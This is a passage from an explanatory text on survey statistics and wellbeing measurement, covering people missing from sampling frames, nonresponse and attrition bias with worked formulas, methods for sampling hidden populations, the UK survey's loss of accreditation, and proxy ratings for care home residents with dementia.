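Household surveys usually exclude people who sleep rough and people who live in what ONS calls communal establishments, such as care homes, prisons, long-stay hospitals, hostels, barracks and student halls. The 2021 census found 1,042,000 residents of these establishments in England and Wales, or 1.7% of the population, according to ONS's *Communal establishment residents, England and Wales* (2023). The table shows some of the main types. The figures include children and some live-in staff.

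| Type of establishment | Residents, March 2021 |
|---|---|
| University halls and boarding schools | 477,000 |
| Care homes | 344,000 |
| Prisons, probation and detention centres | 67,200 |
| Armed forces bases | 42,100 |
| Hostels and shelters for homeless people | 14,100 |
| Hospitals, including secure units | 14,000 |

Survey weights don't correct for the exclusion of these people. In reply to an information request, ONS said it produces a version of the population totals that leaves out people in communal establishments, to match the population its social surveys cover.

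Surveys that exclude people in institutions do so mainly for practical reasons. Schanze (2023), in *Hard to Survey and Negligible?*, lists managers who control access to residents, residents who are too frail to take part or don't speak the survey's language, and the cost of reaching a group that makes up less than 2% of the population. But Schanze also cites an earlier count of more than 150 survey programmes that do cover people in institutions, nearly half of them focused on nursing and retirement homes.

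Statistical offices also argue that the exclusion hardly matters. ONS, for example, says that leaving out communal establishments has little effect on its crime survey. Bowstead, in *Unsettled populations*, traced this claim to a 2008 report that is mostly about the difficulty and cost of including them and mentions the effect on crime rates only in a footnote.

### Groups that surveys miss in practice

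Most UK household surveys draw their samples from the Postcode Address File, the Royal Mail's list of addresses. Lynn considers its coverage good, but it misses some homes that share an address with a business. A bigger problem is that household surveys collect information about usual residents, so they miss "sofa surfers", who stay temporarily with friends or relatives because they have no home of their own. Bramley argues in *Just Measuring the Missing Margins is not Rocket Science* that surveys may miss a substantial part of the most troubled population because of this omission and very low response rates in poor areas.

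In poorer countries, the frame is often an old census. *Addressing Unintentional Exclusion of Vulnerable and Mobile Households in Traditional Surveys* (Thomson, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2020) reports that since 2000, the frames for the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large international programme, had been seven years old on average, and the oldest had been 30. People in settlements that have grown up since the census have too small a chance of selection, or none. Fieldworkers also tend to list the households in an area several months before the interviews, and some people move in between. If they assume each dwelling contains one household, they miss lodgers and families who share a home.

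Thomson and colleagues tested a different method in Kathmandu, Dhaka and Hanoi. They replaced the census with population estimates modelled from satellite images and other recent data, picked small squares of land, and interviewed every household in a square on the day they listed it. They also used a broader definition of a household. The definition in the Demographic and Health Surveys would have left out 10% of the households they found in Kathmandu, 17% in Dhaka and 11% in Hanoi. The Dhaka and Hanoi surveys covered areas where the team expected to find vulnerable and mobile people, so those two figures don't apply to the whole cities. In Kathmandu, the team also ran a conventional two-stage sample, which reached fewer single adults than the new method but more people living in tents and shacks.

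Nomads and displaced people are hard to include because they may have no fixed address. Governments also sometimes keep marginalised groups out of a census deliberately. *Exclusion in household surveys* (Chávez Villegas and Samman, 2015), a report for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, mentions Myanmar, Afghanistan and India as recent examples. Any survey that uses such a census as its frame misses the same people.

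### The coverage bias formula

Let $e$ be the share of the population that the survey excludes, $M_{in}$ the mean score of the people it covers and $M_{out}$ the mean score of the people it leaves out. The true mean is

$$M = (1-e)\,M_{in} + e\,M_{out}.$$

A perfect survey of the covered population gives $M_{in}$, so the error is

$$M_{in} - M = e\,(M_{in} - M_{out}),$$

which is the excluded share times the gap between the two means.

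Suppose a survey excludes 1.3% of the population, which is Schanze's figure for Europe, and the excluded people score 3 points lower on average, a large assumed gap. The published mean is then too high by 0.013 × 3, or about 0.04. That is roughly twice the sampling error of the UK's quarterly mean, but few readers would think it important. The error also largely cancels out in comparisons between years if the excluded share and the gap stay the same.

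Excluding these people has a much larger effect on the count of people with low scores. If 40% of the excluded people and 5% of the others score below 5, the excluded low scorers make up 0.013 × 0.40 = 0.52% of the population, and the included ones 0.987 × 0.05 = 4.94%. The survey therefore misses 0.52 out of 5.46, or about 9.5% of all low scorers. In a country with 55 million adults, that would be 286,000 people.

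Because every score lies between 0 and 10, the error has limits whatever the excluded group would have scored. Suppose the frame excludes 1.7% of the population, and the survey finds a mean of 7.5 and a headcount (the share scoring below 5) of 5%. The true mean is then between 7.37, if everyone excluded scores 0, and 7.54, if they all score 10. The true headcount is between 4.9% and 6.6%. In the worst case, the survey mean is only 0.13 too high, but the survey misses about a quarter of the people who score below 5.

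Suppose that four of the ten low scorers in the example population live in a hostel that the survey doesn't cover. The survey finds 90 people at 8 and six at 3, so the mean is 7.69 instead of 7.5 and the headcount is 6.3% instead of 10%. These are the same figures as if the four had left the country, but a departure would change the figures from one year to the next, whereas people who were always outside the frame cause no visible change.

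### How many people are missing

Schanze used the 2011 census to study the 6.6 million people living in institutions in 30 European countries. Among people aged 85 and over, 15% of women and 8% of men lived in institutions, compared with about 0.6% of women and 1% of men aged 35 to 59. In 11 countries, including the UK and France, there was a second, smaller peak among young people, probably because of student halls, barracks and refugee centres.

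Coverage bias is a serious problem for statistics about very old people. If the 15% of women over 85 who live in institutions score one point lower on average than the others, a household survey, which excludes them, overstates the average for women of that age by 0.15 points. If the gap is three points, the error is 0.45. This exclusion could explain part of any apparent contentment in late old age.

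Schanze concludes that surveys should consider adding residents of retirement and nursing homes, but that people aged 30 to 69 in institutions are too few to be relevant to general social surveys. This advice is reasonable for estimating averages but less convincing for counting people with very low wellbeing, because many prisoners and hostel residents are in that age range. The European census data can't resolve this, because they contain no information about attitudes and don't identify the type of institution, so Schanze had to use age and sex as rough substitutes.

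Worldwide estimates are much rougher. Chávez Villegas and Samman put the number of people missing from survey frames at 300 to 350 million, or 4% to 5% of the world's population at the time. Their figure comes from the researcher Roy Carr-Hill, who combined separate estimates for different groups. Surveys omit at least 45% of these people by design and probably undercount the rest in practice. The total excludes homeless people, who numbered at least 100 million by one 2003 estimate. Carr-Hill has also given a more cautious figure of at least 250 million, whom he describes as the poorest of the poor.

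Estimates of homelessness depend heavily on how it is defined. Chávez Villegas and Samman report that Bangladesh had about 32,000 homeless people in 1999, or 0.02% of its population, while Egypt had 8.1 million in 1996, or 12.4%. Bangladesh counted people whom census staff found in stations, markets and other public places on one night. Egypt also included people living in shacks, on rooftops and in cemeteries.

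### Whether the missing people are less satisfied

The survey behind the regular UK figures doesn't reach prisoners, hostel residents or care home residents, so the figures can't show how satisfied they are. ONS's summary of a scoping study on these groups mentions evidence of low wellbeing in "a range of" them but gives no scores. The size of the gap between these groups and the surveyed population is therefore uncertain, and the evidence on it is mostly indirect.

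Health data suggest how people left out of the sampling frame differ from those in it. In a separate analysis of the 2021 census, ONS found that 7.1% of people in private households had a disability that limited their daily activities a lot. The share was 19.5% in hostels and shelters for homeless people and 13.6% in prisons, but only 2.1% in universities. The university figure is low partly because students are young, but age doesn't explain the high rates in prisons and hostels, which ONS found in every age group.

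People in poor health tend to be less satisfied with their lives, but a gap of 3 points for everyone outside the frame is probably too large. Among older Americans, the gap between those in excellent health and those in poor health was equivalent to only about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Students and soldiers make up half of the people in communal establishments in England and Wales, and there is little reason to expect very low scores from them. The average for all under-25s in the UK was only slightly below the national average in 2022–24. If students and soldiers score the same as people in private households and everyone else in communal establishments scores 3 points lower, the average for communal establishments is 1.5 points lower, and leaving these residents out raises the national mean by less than 0.03 points. A single average for everyone outside private households would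 therefore be of little use, because half of the people it covered would be students and soldiers.

Exclusion biases a survey most when the problem it measures also drives people out of the sampling frame. Bowstead gives the example of domestic abuse, which makes some victims move to refuges, hostels or friends' sofas, where the crime survey can't select them. Among people who contacted housing-related support services because of abuse, 69% of women and 51% of men had relocated. Bowstead applies these rates to all victims and concludes that 23% of women experienced abuse in the year to March 2020, rather than the survey's 7.3%.

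This estimate is far too high, because people who ask a housing service for help are much more likely than other victims to have moved. The calculation also implies about 3.5 million extra female victims outside the frame, more than three times the number of people of both sexes in all communal establishments in England and Wales. The support services recorded just over 18,000 moves to temporary accommodation a year, equal to less than 1% of the 2.3 million victims in the survey's estimate. That is a lower limit, because many people who flee never contact such a service.

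### How to reach them

Institutions are the easiest place to start, because they know who lives there. A researcher can draw a random sample of care homes or prisons and then a random sample of residents in each. HM Inspectorate of Prisons already does something similar in England and Wales. Bowstead reports that over 100,000 prisoners have answered the inspectorate's surveys since 2000, which cover safety, health, family visits and other aspects of prison life. The inspectorate chooses prisons for operational reasons, so the sample in any one year isn't random, but it visits each prison at least once every five years. The four ONS wellbeing questions would add about a minute and a half per person to such a survey. In care homes, dementia prevents some residents from answering at all, which a later section discusses.

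Researchers can sample people without a fixed address through services such as food banks, soup runs and advice centres. Bramley and colleagues used this approach to estimate how many people in the UK are destitute. Frequent visitors are more likely to be in the sample, so researchers have to ask how often people come and give frequent visitors less weight. Someone who visits a soup run every day is seven times as likely to be there on a random day as someone who comes once a week, and should get a seventh of the weight. The method misses people who avoid services. Even in Scotland, where the official homelessness system is the most inclusive in Britain, about 30% of adults who reported having been homeless had not applied to their local authority for help.

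Time and location sampling extends this idea to places that aren't services. Researchers list where and when members of a group gather, such as a railway station late at night or a street corner where day labourers wait for work. They choose some of these times and places at random and interview people there. Again, they need to know how often each person goes to such places, and they miss anyone who never does.

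Respondent-driven sampling is useful for people who are hidden but know each other, such as undocumented migrants. Researchers start with a few members of the group and give each of them a small number of coupons to pass on to others, who then recruit further people in the same way. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon. If person $i$ has $d_i$ contacts in the group and a score of $x_i$, a common estimate of the group's mean is

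$$\frac{\sum_i x_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}.$$

Suppose one sofa surfer has 20 contacts and scores 6, while another has 5 contacts and scores 3. The plain average is 4.5, but the weighted average is 3.6, because the second person represents four times as many people. The estimate is only reliable if people pass on coupons more or less at random, know how many contacts they have, and belong to one connected network. An isolated person has almost no chance of taking part.

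Capture-recapture estimates the size of a group from the overlap between two lists. If a hostel has a list of 200 homeless people, a soup run has a list of 150, and 50 names are on both, then the hostel's list contains a third of the soup run's users. If it also contains a third of all homeless people in the area, there are 600 of them. The two lists contain 300 different people, so another 300 are on neither. The general formula is

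$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of people on both. The estimate is too low if people who use one service are especially likely to use the other. ONS used a version of this method in the 2021 census to correct its count of people in small communal establishments, with a follow-up survey as the second list. For large establishments it used administrative records instead.

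One-night counts are simpler but harder to interpret. Chávez Villegas and Samman describe a count in Indianapolis that found 1,599 homeless people on one night in 2013, while another study estimated that 4,800 to 8,000 people were homeless at some point in the year. The figures differ partly because the counters missed some people and partly because many people are homeless for only some of the year.

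Prison registers and other administrative records can provide a group's size and age structure and a list to sample from. They can't replace interviews because, as Bramley points out, wellbeing can only be measured by asking people. Records can also become unavailable. Bowstead's data on people fleeing abuse came from a national programme that ended in 2011, and researchers have had no equivalent dataset since.

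All these methods cost more per interview than a household survey, but they don't need many interviews to improve the national figures. If researchers interviewed 1,000 people at random from the excluded 1.3% and found that 40% scored below 5, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 3 percentage points. Because the group is so small, the resulting margin in the national headcount would be only 0.04 percentage points, compared with a correction of about 0.46 points. Sampling whole hostels or prisons at a time would widen the margin, but probably not enough to make the correction useless. A bigger difficulty is that the same person may sleep on a sofa one week and in a hostel the next, and a survey that covers both has to avoid counting them twice.

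### The UK scoping study

In the late 2010s, ONS and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that works on poverty, commissioned a study of how to include people outside private households in official figures on living standards and wellbeing. In *Scoping project to investigate the alternatives for including non-household populations*, Bramley, Sosenko and Wood (2018) reviewed nine categories of communal resident and proposed ways to survey each, from online questionnaires for students in halls to extra questions in existing surveys of the armed forces. They recommended asking everyone the four ONS wellbeing questions, and testing whether samples of homeless people drawn from services give similar results to samples drawn from accommodation. Bramley called it "the best opportunity in a generation" to include these groups in official statistics.

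A second stage was supposed to test the proposals in practice, but nobody had commissioned it when ONS published its summary of the first.

The idea came up again a few years later as part of a wider effort to make official data more inclusive. The UK Statistics Authority's *Inclusive Data Taskforce Implementation Plan* said that in the first half of 2022 ONS would research the value of surveying people outside private households and the best way to do it. A year later, the Authority's *Embedding Inclusivity in UK data* (2023) reported that ONS had paused this research while it reviewed existing data, and would carry it out in 2023 "subject to funding".

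The programme's final review, the UK Statistics Authority's *Annual report on progress towards the implementation of the Inclusive Data Taskforce*, classed 88% of the 339 commitments as complete or on track. Its examples of progress include in-depth interviews with survivors of domestic abuse and with Gypsy and Traveller communities. Such interviews can describe people's lives, but can't show how many score below 5. ONS's *Inclusive Data Charter monitoring form* (2026) lists similar examples and plans for a 2031 census, but no wellbeing survey of people outside private households. The form's list is not exhaustive, but the second stage appears never to have gone ahead. In slides on destitution, Bramley (2026) still lists the lack of coverage of sofa surfers and high-risk people outside private households as a weakness of mainstream surveys.

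## People who are sampled but do not answer

Many people selected for a survey never answer it. Unlike people outside the sampling frame, they could have been in the data, but the interviewer never found them at home, or they refused. Others answer one round of a panel survey and drop out before the next, which statisticians call attrition. If those who answer differ in wellbeing from those who don't, the published figure has nonresponse bias.

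In the UK, most sampled people who give no wellbeing answers never reach the wellbeing questions. Only about 1% of people refuse each question once an interviewer asks it. People whose relatives answer the rest of the survey for them also have no wellbeing score, and the next section covers them. The Labour Force Survey, which supplies part of the UK wellbeing sample, had a response rate of 12.7% in July to September 2023 and 21.3% in January to March 2025. These figures come from *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026), a report by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of UK official statistics.

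### The nonresponse formula

Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ answers if selected, $x_i$ their score, $\bar p$ the average probability and $M$ the true mean. In a large sample, the average answer is close to $\sum_i p_i x_i / \sum_i p_i$, because people who are more likely to answer appear more often. Subtracting the true mean gives

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i} - M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, x)}{\bar p}.$$

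The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(p,x)$, is the average of $p_i x_i$ minus the product of the averages of $p_i$ and $x_i$. It is positive if satisfied people are more likely to answer, and zero if willingness to answer has no linear relationship with satisfaction.

Suppose the 90 people at 8 in the example population answer with probability 0.4 and the 10 people at 3 with probability 0.2. If a survey approaches all 100, the expected responses are 36 answers of 8 and two answers of 3, which average 7.74, or 0.24 above the true average of 7.5. The formula gives the same bias. The average of $p_i x_i$ is 2.94, and the product of the averages is 0.38 × 7.5 = 2.85, so the covariance is 0.09 and the bias is 0.09/0.38, or 0.24.

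Now suppose the ten become harder to interview and their probability of answering falls to 0.1. The survey can then expect 36 answers of 8 and one answer of 3. The mean rises to 7.86 and the headcount falls from 5.3% to 2.7%, although nobody's wellbeing has changed and the true headcount is still 10%. The overall response rate falls only from 38% to 37%, which would not cause concern.

A large fall in the response rate can also be harmless. If both groups become half as likely to answer, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the response rate drops to 19% but the mean stays at 7.74. The response rate is therefore a poor guide to bias unless we also know who stopped answering.

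### Hard-to-reach respondents

Nobody knows the scores of people who don't answer, so researchers can't calculate the covariance directly, but they can look at people who almost didn't answer. Someone who takes part after the tenth call would have been a nonrespondent in a survey that stopped after nine.

Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions regarding cross-group differences in happiness depend on difficulty of reaching respondents*, applied this idea to the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, using the number of calls made to each participant. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were hard to reach. The survey's conclusion about which sex is happier could therefore reverse if interviewers made more calls.

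Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of each sex are easy to reach, a third are hard to reach and a third never answer. Women's wellbeing scores average 7.8 in the easy-to-reach group and 7.5 in the hard-to-reach group, while men's average 7.5 and 7.6. Among respondents, women therefore average 7.65 and men 7.55. If the trends continue, the women who never answer would average 7.2 and the men 7.7, which puts men ahead by 7.6 to 7.5 in the whole population. Heffetz and Rabin suggest extrapolating in this way, or giving hard-to-reach respondents more weight.

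In *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias*, Heffetz and Reeves (2016) found the same pattern in a large American health survey, but with smaller differences. That survey asked about satisfaction with life in general, whereas the Michigan survey asked about happiness on the previous day.

Hard-to-reach people are not always unhappier. Heffetz and Reeves also studied the survey behind the official US unemployment rate. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, 8.0% of people in the labour force reached on the first visit were unemployed, compared with 6.5% of those who took three or more visits. In the health survey, hard-to-reach people had higher incomes and were less often obese. Many of them were probably at work when the interviewer called.

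Unemployed people tend to be less satisfied with their lives, so a survey that finds them at home more easily can underestimate average satisfaction. If the ten low scorers in the example population answer with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4, the measured mean is 7.29 and the headcount is 14.3%.

Extrapolation also assumes that people who never answer resemble the hardest-to-reach respondents more than the average respondent. Two studies that Heffetz and Reeves discuss could check this because they had records on nonrespondents. Lin and Schaeffer (1995) found that the trends mostly did not continue among nonrespondents in a survey about child support, but Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann (2010) found that they did continue in a survey of welfare recipients. Because the evidence is so thin, extrapolated figures are more useful as a warning that the published average may be biased than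 as a replacement for it.

### Unhappy or just unwilling

Someone may need many calls because they are rarely at home or because they don't want to take part. *Dissatisfied with Life or with Being Interviewed* (Chadi, 2014) examines unwillingness using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. People who were about to quit the panel reported lower life satisfaction than those who stayed. Unhappy people may avoid surveys, or people who are tired of being interviewed may give lower scores whatever their lives are like.

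To separate these explanations, Chadi used interviewer departures as an instrumental variable. When an interviewer leaves the panel, the people they visited are more likely to quit too, for a reason that presumably has little to do with their own lives. The method in effect compares answers given to interviewers who left the following year with answers given to interviewers who stayed, and attributes the difference to the respondents' motivation. The results suggest that low motivation lowers reported satisfaction. The effect was stronger among younger people, married people living with their spouse and people with children, which is more consistent with respondents being busy than with their being unhappy.

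The technique works only if an interviewer's departure is related to the earlier answers through motivation alone. It would give misleading results if, for instance, interviewers were more likely to quit in places where life was getting worse. The result also does not show that unhappy people answer as readily as others, since both explanations can be true at once.

If Chadi is right, a higher response rate doesn't necessarily bring the average closer to the truth. Suppose a survey persuades reluctant people to take part, and they are as satisfied as everyone else but give scores half a point too low. If they make up a fifth of respondents, the average falls by 0.1. When they later drop out, the average rises by 0.1 and wellbeing appears to have improved.

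In panel surveys, answering the same questions every year can also change people's answers. The Swiss Household Panel has run annually since 1999 and added new samples in 2004 and 2013. Its wellbeing scores declined between 2000 and 2015, while those in the European Social Survey, which interviews new people each time, stayed roughly constant. People with characteristics associated with low wellbeing were more likely to leave the Swiss panel, which should have raised its average. But scores also shifted during people's first five rounds of interviews, new participants scored higher than existing ones, and the participants were ageing. The decline disappeared once all these factors were taken into account, although their effects were hard to separate.

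So a panel can show a decline that didn't happen, even while it loses its least satisfied members. This matters because only panels can identify which people got worse off, as an earlier section explained.

### Weighting and imputation

Statisticians usually correct for nonresponse by weighting. They divide the population into cells, such as districts, and weight the respondents in each cell up to the cell's known size. In the first section's example, this gives the true mean of 7.5 if the ten low scorers are the only people in their district.

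But suppose ten people who score 8 live in the same district as the ten low scorers. Four of them answer, along with two of the low scorers, so the district's measured mean is 6.33 instead of the true 5.5. The weighted national mean is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6.33 = 7.67, and weighting removes less than a third of the error. If the weighting cells are men and women, with five low scorers of each sex, weighting removes none of the error.

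Weighting is only correct if, within each cell, people who answer have the same average score as people who don't. Statisticians describe this as answers being "missing at random" within cells. Data on respondents alone can't prove this, but they can cast doubt on it. The American health survey weights its answers to match up to 12 sets of population totals, including age, ethnicity, education and home ownership. Heffetz and Reeves found that after this weighting, the obesity rate was 29.4% among the people who were easiest to reach and 26.1% among the hardest. If this trend continues among nonrespondents, the survey overstates obesity.

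Researchers who run a panel survey have more information about people who do not answer, because they know what the dropouts said in the earlier round.

- **Inverse probability weighting:** They estimate each person's probability of answering again from the first-round data, including the person's wellbeing score. They then weight each second-round respondent by one divided by that probability. Someone with a 20% chance of answering stands for five people.
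- **Multiple imputation by chained equations:** They start with rough guesses for the missing values, then predict each variable in turn from all the others, adding random variation, and go round repeatedly until the predictions settle. They do this several times to get several complete datasets and average the results. The differences between the datasets show how uncertain the filled-in values are.
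- **Last observation carried forward:** They copy each dropout's previous answer into the new round.

All three can fail if people drop out because their lives have just got worse. Suppose everyone in the example population answers the first round, and ten of the people at 8 then fall to 3. The true mean drops from 7.5 to 7.0. In the second round, people now at 8 answer with probability 0.4 and people now at 3 with probability 0.2. Knowing only the first-round scores and the second-round answers, the researchers would get these results on average:

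| Method | Second-round mean | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| True figure | 7.00 | 0.50 |
| No correction | 7.44 | 0.06 |
| Last observation carried forward | 7.40 | 0.10 |
| Multiple imputation | 7.24 | 0.26 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 7.24 | 0.26 |

Every correction helps, but even the best ones recover only about half of the fall. People who scored 8 in the first round and then dropped out did worse than those who scored 8 and stayed, but these corrections assume that both groups did equally well. Carrying the last answer forward assumes that the dropouts' scores did not change.

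These corrections can still change a study's conclusions. The *Cohort update* of the Global Flourishing Study reports that the study began with more than 200,000 adults from 21 countries and one territory. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2026), in *Panel Attrition, Data Imputation and Age Patterns in Subjective Ill-being*, found that many of them dropped out before the second round. Attrition was highest among the young, especially those who had answered the first round online. An analysis of the second round that ignored attrition would not have revealed that distress and similar problems decline with age. After correcting for it with each of the three methods above, Blanchflower and colleagues concluded that the decline appears in both rounds.

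All three methods rely on what the dropouts said in the first round, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. Carrying those answers forward, in particular, tends to reproduce the first round's age pattern. The result is good evidence that attrition distorted the uncorrected figures, but weaker evidence about how the young people who left were doing by the second round.

### Telephone and web surveys

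The way a survey asks its questions affects both who answers and what they say. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2025), in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates*, found that people in the Global Flourishing Study tended to report higher wellbeing to a telephone interviewer than in a web questionnaire. One plausible reason is that people don't like telling a stranger they are unhappy. The paper also re-examined 23 earlier studies that had used the data without considering how people were surveyed, and found that the results differed between telephone and web.

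A change in the mix of methods can therefore change an average by itself. If people score half a point higher by telephone and the telephone share of interviews rises from 50% to 70%, the average rises by 0.1. In a panel, the telephone share could rise simply because web respondents drop out faster.

Blanchflower and Bryson (2026), in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode*, compared 23 countries that appear in three international surveys. Web surveys gave the clearest evidence that young people are worse off than older people. The higher rates of distress among the young were far less apparent in telephone surveys. But nobody assigned people to telephone or web at random, so the young people who answer online may differ from those who pick up the phone. An experiment with random assignment would help settle how much of the gap comes from the survey method, though people could still drop out at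 different rates.

If under-25s in the UK report less distress by telephone than they feel, a survey that relies on telephone interviews understates the problem. If the mix of interview methods changed between 2012–13 and 2022–24, that change could explain some of the apparent fall in their life satisfaction. The rise in hospital admissions of children for mental health concerns is useful evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers, but it has other weaknesses, such as changes in who seeks or gets treatment.

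### The status of the UK survey

The Annual Population Survey, the source of the UK's detailed wellbeing figures, combines two of the Labour Force Survey's five rounds of interviews with extra local samples. When response to the Labour Force Survey collapsed in 2023, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) removed the accredited status of that survey's estimates. Accreditation means that OSR has reviewed the statistics and found that they meet its standards of trustworthiness, quality and value.

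In October 2024, ONS asked for the same to happen to the Annual Population Survey. Its Deputy National Statistician, Mike Keoghan, reported that national results were still reasonably robust, but that some regional breakdowns had too few respondents to publish. The head of OSR agreed in *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status for the estimates ONS produces* (Humpherson, 2024). ONS then paused its bulletin on personal wellbeing in each local authority, but planned to keep publishing national and regional averages every quarter.

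Response levels in the Labour Force Survey have since improved, and by late 2025 they were close to those before the pandemic, according to OSR. Then an operational error left the survey short of telephone interviewers in May and June 2026, and it lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19% of the total for the second to fifth rounds. The Annual Population Survey uses the fifth round, so it probably lost some interviews too. ONS also removed the Annual Population Survey's extra Scottish sample from 2026 and plans to cut the extra English one, according to Research Live's *ONS outlines details of health, wellbeing and climate statistics cuts*.

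The suspension has now become a cancellation. In August 2026, *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* (McKeown and Woolford, 2026) set out ONS's proposals for the statistics based on the two surveys. The reply, *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, said that OSR would cancel the statistics' accreditation, including that of the personal wellbeing bulletin. According to the letter, ONS isn't currently trying to regain the status because its priority is a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, and the decision does not reflect concerns about the statistics' quality. However, ONS still labelled its headline wellbeing bulletin of September 2026 as accredited.

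Even at a response rate of 21.3%, if respondents average 7.5, the average for the whole sample could in principle be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.5. The true figure is certainly much closer to 7.5 than to either extreme, but small differences matter too. If the other 78.7% score just 0.1 points lower than the respondents, the unweighted mean is 0.08 too high, about four times the sampling error of the UK's quarterly figure. Interviewing more people at the same response rate wouldn't reduce this error.

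Weighting removes some of the bias from nonresponse, but probably not all. Research for the Scottish Government found that three large Scottish surveys underrepresent younger people, private renters, people from minority ethnic backgrounds and people in deprived areas. ONS's wellbeing weights take account of age, housing tenure and country of birth, but the documented list of weighting variables doesn't include ethnicity or neighbourhood deprivation.

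An independent review has recommended exploring whether to make the Labour Force Survey compulsory, but there is no clear public position on this yet. Compulsion would bring in many of the missing people, including some whose lives are going badly and some who resent being interviewed and may give lower scores for that reason. Average life satisfaction could then fall in the first year without anyone's life getting worse, so ONS would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while to measure the difference.

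## People who cannot answer for themselves

Even a compulsory survey would get no usable answer from some of the people it selected. Someone with advanced dementia may not be able to hold the life satisfaction question in mind long enough to choose a number. People with severe intellectual disabilities, people who can barely communicate after a stroke, people who are very ill, and young children may also be unable to answer it. Some of them could answer a simpler question, or the same question with help, but others could not answer in any format.

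Many people who cannot answer for themselves live in care homes, which the main UK survey doesn't cover, but others live with relatives and have the same chance of selection as anyone else. Survey designers must either leave this second group out or accept proxy reports, in which someone else answers questions about the person's wellbeing.

### The UK rule on proxy answers

ONS doesn't accept proxy reports on wellbeing. It gives anyone without a personal interview a weight of zero and weights up similar adults to compensate. If an 80-year-old woman with dementia lives with her daughter, other women of about 80 who could complete the interview stand in for her. Weighting assumes that missing people would have answered like their stand-ins. That is especially doubtful here, because poor health is often the reason someone can't answer, and ONS doesn't match on health.

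When ONS last revised its description of the method, in September 2018, a year's data had around 320,000 respondents but only about 150,000 valid wellbeing responses. If a fifth of the respondents were under 16, roughly as in the whole population, about 106,000 of the 170,000 without a valid response were adults. Some of them declined, and many were probably out when the interviewer called. A man who was at work that day and a man with severe brain damage both get a weight of zero, and the documentation doesn't separate them, so the figures can't show how many people were unable to answer.

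The survey's age limit of 16 leaves out teenagers who could answer for themselves as well as infants who couldn't.

### Ratings by staff and relatives

One reason to refuse proxy reports is that two people who know someone well can disagree about how that person is doing. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) compares 1,056 pairs of ratings from 86 care homes across England. In each pair, a member of staff and a relative filled in the same questionnaire, DEMQOL-Proxy, about the same resident. The correlation between staff and relatives' scores was 0.35, where 1 would mean that they ranked the residents identically and 0 would mean no relationship.

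The median scores were close, at 104 from staff and 101 from relatives. But when asked for a single overall rating, 28% of relatives called the resident's quality of life poor, compared with 10.7% of staff. So using relatives' answers instead of staff's would barely change an average, but it would make the count of people with a poor quality of life 2.6 times as high.

Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 12 staff and 12 relatives about how they had chosen their ratings. Staff often equated good care with a good life. One nurse found it upsetting to think that a resident might not have a good life, because it made her wonder whether she was doing something wrong. A resident's son had objected to this: "aren't we confusing quality of care with quality of life?" Relatives tended to compare the resident with the person they used to know, and some were grieving for that person. Staff may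 therefore rate a resident's life too high because a low rating would reflect badly on their care, and relatives may rate it too low because of their own loss.

Both staff and relatives gave higher ratings to residents with more severe dementia. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the raters thought being aware of one's dependency makes life worse. That may be right, but residents with the most severe dementia are the least able to confirm it.

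### The disability paradox

People with serious disabilities often rate their own lives much higher than outsiders do, a pattern known as the disability paradox. Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures*, found a similar gap among 726 residents of 50 English care homes, 377 of whom answered for themselves. Residents, staff and relatives all used the EQ-5D-5L, a health questionnaire that asks about problems in five areas and converts the answers into a score with a maximum of 1. Among residents rated by both themselves and staff, the average score was 0.78 from residents and 0.53 from staff. Among those rated by both themselves and a relative, it was 0.69 from residents and 0.41 from relatives.

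The table shows the share of raters who reported no problems in each area.

| Area | Residents | Staff | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 66% | 37% | 19% |
| Self-care | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Usual activities | 81% | 64% | 25% |
| Pain or discomfort | 72% | 72% | 46% |
| Anxiety or depression | 73% | 69% | 46% |

Staff rated all 726 residents, including those who couldn't rate themselves, so the columns don't cover exactly the same people. Residents and staff still gave similar answers on pain and anxiety, but very different ones on self-care.

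It is hard to believe that three-quarters of these residents could wash and dress without difficulty. Some had probably forgotten how much help they needed, or didn't recognise it. Griffiths and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which almost half of residents gave themselves the highest possible score. On this reading, the answers people with dementia give about themselves are partly an effect of the illness.

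These results can also be read more favourably, because people adapt to disability. According to interview studies, people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare them with how they used to be. Residents in the study by Griffiths and colleagues also filled in the QOL-AD, a simply worded questionnaire of 15 questions, each with four possible answers. They averaged 42.5 out of 60, or just below "good" per question, and their answers were consistent with one another. If they had ticked the best option regardless of the question, they would have scored much higher.

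I think the favourable reading is stronger for life satisfaction than for health. A resident who says she can dress herself when she can't is wrong. But if she has forgotten that she needs help and is content, she is right to say she is satisfied. Her answer stops being useful if she doesn't understand the question or says whatever she thinks the interviewer wants to hear. Even an accurate answer is weak evidence about the quality of her care, since people can get used to bad care.

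All of this evidence comes from people who could answer. The other 349 residents may have been just as content or much less so, and no comparison with self-reports can show which.

Relatives gave the lowest ratings in this study, but their ratings correlated more strongly with residents' own EQ-5D-5L scores (0.45) than staff ratings did (0.18), although only 81 residents had a rating from a relative. The stronger correlation matters because a statistician can correct for raters who are always about 0.3 too low, but not for raters who can't tell which residents are doing badly.

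### Whose view the proxy should give

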